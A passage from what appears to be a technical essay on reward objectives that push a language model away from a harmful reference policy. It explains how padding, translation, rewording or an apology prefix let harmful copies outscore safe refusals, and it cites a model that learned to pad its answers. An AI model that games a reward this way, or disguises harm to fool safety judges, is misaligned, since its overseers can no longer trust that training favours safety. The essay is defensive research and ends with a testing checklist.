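If "Okay" is one token, the copy that starts every answer with it is now at a distance of 1. The policy that always refuses is at 0.9 × 200 = 180, so the two are now in the right order.

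But a policy can put 500 tokens of harmless text, such as part of a cookery article, before each of B's answers. Deleting this text recovers B, so the distance is at most 500. It is at least 500 because answer length is an allowed scoring function (one edit changes it by at most 1) and the average length has risen by 500. The padded copy therefore scores 500 against the refuser's 180, with no reduction in harm. If it pads only the harmful answers, it still scores 450.

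A safe policy could pad its refusals too, but a policy that always refuses and one that copies B can differ in score by at most 180 points if their padding is the same. Each extra token of padding adds another point, without limit, so training can raise the score more through padding than through refusals.

Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer answer caps it at 1. This doesn't help with a copy that translates every answer into French, which scores close to 1 because nearly every token changes, while the refuser scores at most 0.9.

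The problem comes from defining distance as the largest gap over a class of functions. If harm belongs to that class, keeping the distance small limits the change in harm. But when P should move away from B, a large distance shows only that *some* function has a large gap, and that function may just measure length. An avoidance objective would do better to use several plausible measures of harm and reward the *smallest* improvement among them.

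The example can also be used to test any other cost function. A policy that replaces B's harmful answer with a disguised version scores 0.9 times the cost between the two versions, and the refuser scores 0.9 times the cost between the harmful answer and the refusal. The policies are ranked correctly only if the refusal is further from the harmful answer than every disguised version is. A cost function that passed this test for all disguises and all safe answers would already be a harm classifier, since an answer's distance from the harmful one would show whether it was harmful.

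### Costs based on meaning

An embedding model turns a word or text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The distance between two lists can then serve as the cost.

In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) do this one token at a time. They replace the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions, which weights each shift of probability by the distance between token embeddings. Moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" then adds less to the total than moving it to "table", while JS counts both moves equally. Computing the distance exactly over a whole vocabulary would take too long, so they add an entropy term that allows a fast approximation. Training took only 2.5% longer than with KL.

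The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a two-billion-parameter model trained with each penalty to the same model trained with reverse KL.

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 4% | 56% |
| JS | 20% | 42% |
| TV | 5% | 38% |
| Chi-squared | 54% | 34% |
| Wasserstein | 61% | 62% |

The Wasserstein penalty was the only one to win clearly on both tasks, though its win rate on summaries fell to 53% with a seven-billion-parameter model. The dialogue comparison focused on helpfulness, so it isn't evidence about harm.

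The penalty also captured meaning only weakly. Its correlation with BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. It mostly rose and fell with the KL penalty, with a correlation of 0.92. A penalty that compares single tokens can't reflect how one small word changes the meaning of a whole sentence.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) instead compares whole answers. Its method picks the sampled answer with the highest reward after subtracting a Wasserstein penalty. It measures the distance between two answers by the cosine distance between their sentence embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Since each candidate is a single answer, the penalty is its average distance from the reference policy's answers.

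But embeddings of whole texts can miss a reversal of meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tests this more systematically on statements of decisions. Reversing a decision usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal appeared to move the embedding less than the restatement did. When the tests matched the two kinds of edit for the number of words shared with the original, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the embeddings respond to meaning, but the number of shared words can have a larger effect. An optimiser that must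 move away from B can change any number of words, so it can do this by rewording the harmful answer.

Padding also works against embeddings. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted meaningless filler text into documents. With filler equal to 20% of the content, similarity to the original fell to 0.82 for one group of models when the filler came first, but only to 0.97 when it came last. For another group, it stayed at 0.98 and 0.999. The researchers also cut off any text beyond a model's maximum input length, so enough padding at the start would remove the harmful answer from the comparison. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) finds the same emphasis on openings in a commercial model. On one dataset, the embedding of a full text had a similarity of 0.87 to that of its beginning and 0.73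 to that of its end.

### Padding in practice

A language model learned to pad its answers when training rewarded distance between embeddings. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question and gave a bonus that grew as the directions of the answers' embeddings diverged. On school mathematics problems, they combined this bonus with a reward for the correct final answer.

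The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. For example, after correctly working out that Gretchen has 110 coins, it added a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The researchers then multiplied the bonus by the similarity between the question and the answer, so that irrelevant text would earn less. After this change, the model solved a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks and then added one about Bobby's dog.

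Repairing the distance was not enough to stop the padding, which ended when a reward model that judged the entire response replaced the correct-answer reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds a similar safeguard into its objective. An answer earns a reward for being different only if its quality passes a threshold, and the objective subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.

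These experiments rewarded a model for giving answers that differed from each other, and involved no harmful policy. They show that a model can learn the padding strategy in training, but not how often this would happen under an avoidance objective.

### Kernel distances

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an IPM based on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two outputs are. Its square is

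MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent outputs of P, and y and y′ are independent outputs of Q. The distance is large when outputs resemble others from the same policy more than they resemble those from the other policy. With many common kernels, as *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes in comparing model-written and human text, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

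Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is easy to estimate from samples, but a kernel with values between 0 and 1 limits MMD² to 2, so it can saturate too. The usual Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ is a width the designer chooses. At d = 3σ the kernel has fallen to about 0.01, so moving the embeddings further apart barely increases MMD.

*AgentProv* (2026) uses the simplest kernel, which is 1 if two outputs match exactly and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences in probability. It is 1.64 between B and the copy that says "Okay" and 1.62 between B and the refuser, so the copy again measures as farther from B. The kernel suits *AgentProv*'s purpose, which is to check whether a company that sells access to a model is serving the model it advertises, because any difference in how the model chooses its tools is relevant to that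 check.

With a kernel based on meaning, replacing the harmful answer with a disguised version gives an MMD² of 1.62(1 − t), where t is the similarity between the two versions. The refuser's MMD² is 1.62(1 − s), where s is the similarity between the harmful answer and the refusal. The order again depends on whether s or t is larger, so a kernel built on embeddings has the same weaknesses as the embeddings. The choice between Wasserstein and MMD matters less than the choice of cost or kernel. *WASD* (2026), which uses embedding costs to distil language models, points out that, for suitable costs, the Wasserstein distance turns into a squared MMD as the weight on the entropy term goes from zero to infinity.

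Much of the recent work uses these distances to measure closeness, where meaningless differences cause fewer problems. *Open CDLM* (2026), for instance, measures the quality of generated text by its MMD from real text, using the internal states of GPT-2.

### Distances between consequences

A designer could compare the consequences of the outputs instead of their text. Following dangerous instructions has the same result whether or not the instructions begin with "Okay", so the prefix and the padding would add almost nothing to the distance. Occupancy measures come close to this for robots because they record which states each policy reaches, but for a chatbot, someone would have to predict what readers do with its answers.

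Consequences can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose B is a delivery robot that sometimes hits pedestrians. A copy that hits just as many but works in another town reaches entirely different states. The designer still has to decide which changes count, as in skill discovery, where robots increased the measured distance by waving an arm.

Chang and colleagues show how to exclude one kind of irrelevant difference exactly. They average each scoring function over all rotations of the robot and its surroundings, so walking north and walking east get the same score when the skills are rotated to match. They prove that, if the environment itself is symmetric, the averaged scoring functions still include a best solution. This works because the designer knows every rotation in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to reword a harmful answer.

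### Using a harm classifier

With the single function h, every harmful copy of B scores zero and the refuser scores 0.9. Maximising h(B) − h(P), without the absolute value, also avoids rewarding extra harm when B does harm less than half the time. But h(B) is a constant, so maximising the difference just means minimising h(P), regardless of B. The objective is then an ordinary learned reward, with whatever errors the classifier makes.

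A harmful copy can exploit those errors too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language models pairs of answers to sensitive prompts and asked which was safer. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. That answer still went on to give the harmful content, such as a set of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory.

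The correct verdict was always a tie, but nine of the 11 judges favoured the version with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest margin. Command R favoured the version without it by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral. If an apology lowered a classifier's harm score for a dangerous answer from 1 to 0, a copy of B that apologised before every answer would score 0.9, the same as the refuser.

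In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and adding the apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. But judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily harder to fool, so high accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show that a judge is hard to fool.

A classifier still has an advantage over a general distance, because people can find its errors by labeling answers. Several classifiers with different biases are better than one, particularly if the objective counts only the smallest improvement among their scores. An apology would then earn no credit if Command R and GPT-4 Turbo were used together. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried panels combining the judges' verdicts, which made the results more robust but didn't remove the sensitivity. A cap on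 probability ratios can limit how far training exploits the remaining errors.

### How to check a distance objective

A developer can test any of these objectives before training with it:

1. Take the harmful policy's answers and make several copies that change the text but not the harm. Add a word, an apology or a long passage of padding, or paraphrase and translate the answers. Score each copy on the full objective, including any reward and penalties.
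2. Score some policies that are known to be safe. Include one that refuses in the harmful policy's own words, since it gets the least credit for irrelevant differences.
3. Compare the best score among the harmful copies with the worst score among the safe policies. If a harmful copy scores as high as a safe policy, the objective doesn't reliably favour safety, and better optimisation won't fix it.

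Trying more than one copy is important because edit distance passes with the one-word prefix (1 against 180) but fails with the padding (500 against 180).

If an objective rewards closeness to a trusted policy, its distance should be small for a safe answer in new words and large for an answer that a small edit has made dangerous. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) applies a similar check to embedding models by comparing how far negated sentences and sentences with only harmless noise are from the originals. The results differ sharply between models. With FastText, an older method, the negated sentences were closer to the originals than the noisy ones were.

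The developer should repeat the check during training and have people read the answers that contribute most to the distance. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues blocked irrelevant padding, their model then produced padding that looked relevant. A list of copies written in advance would probably have missed Bobby's dog.
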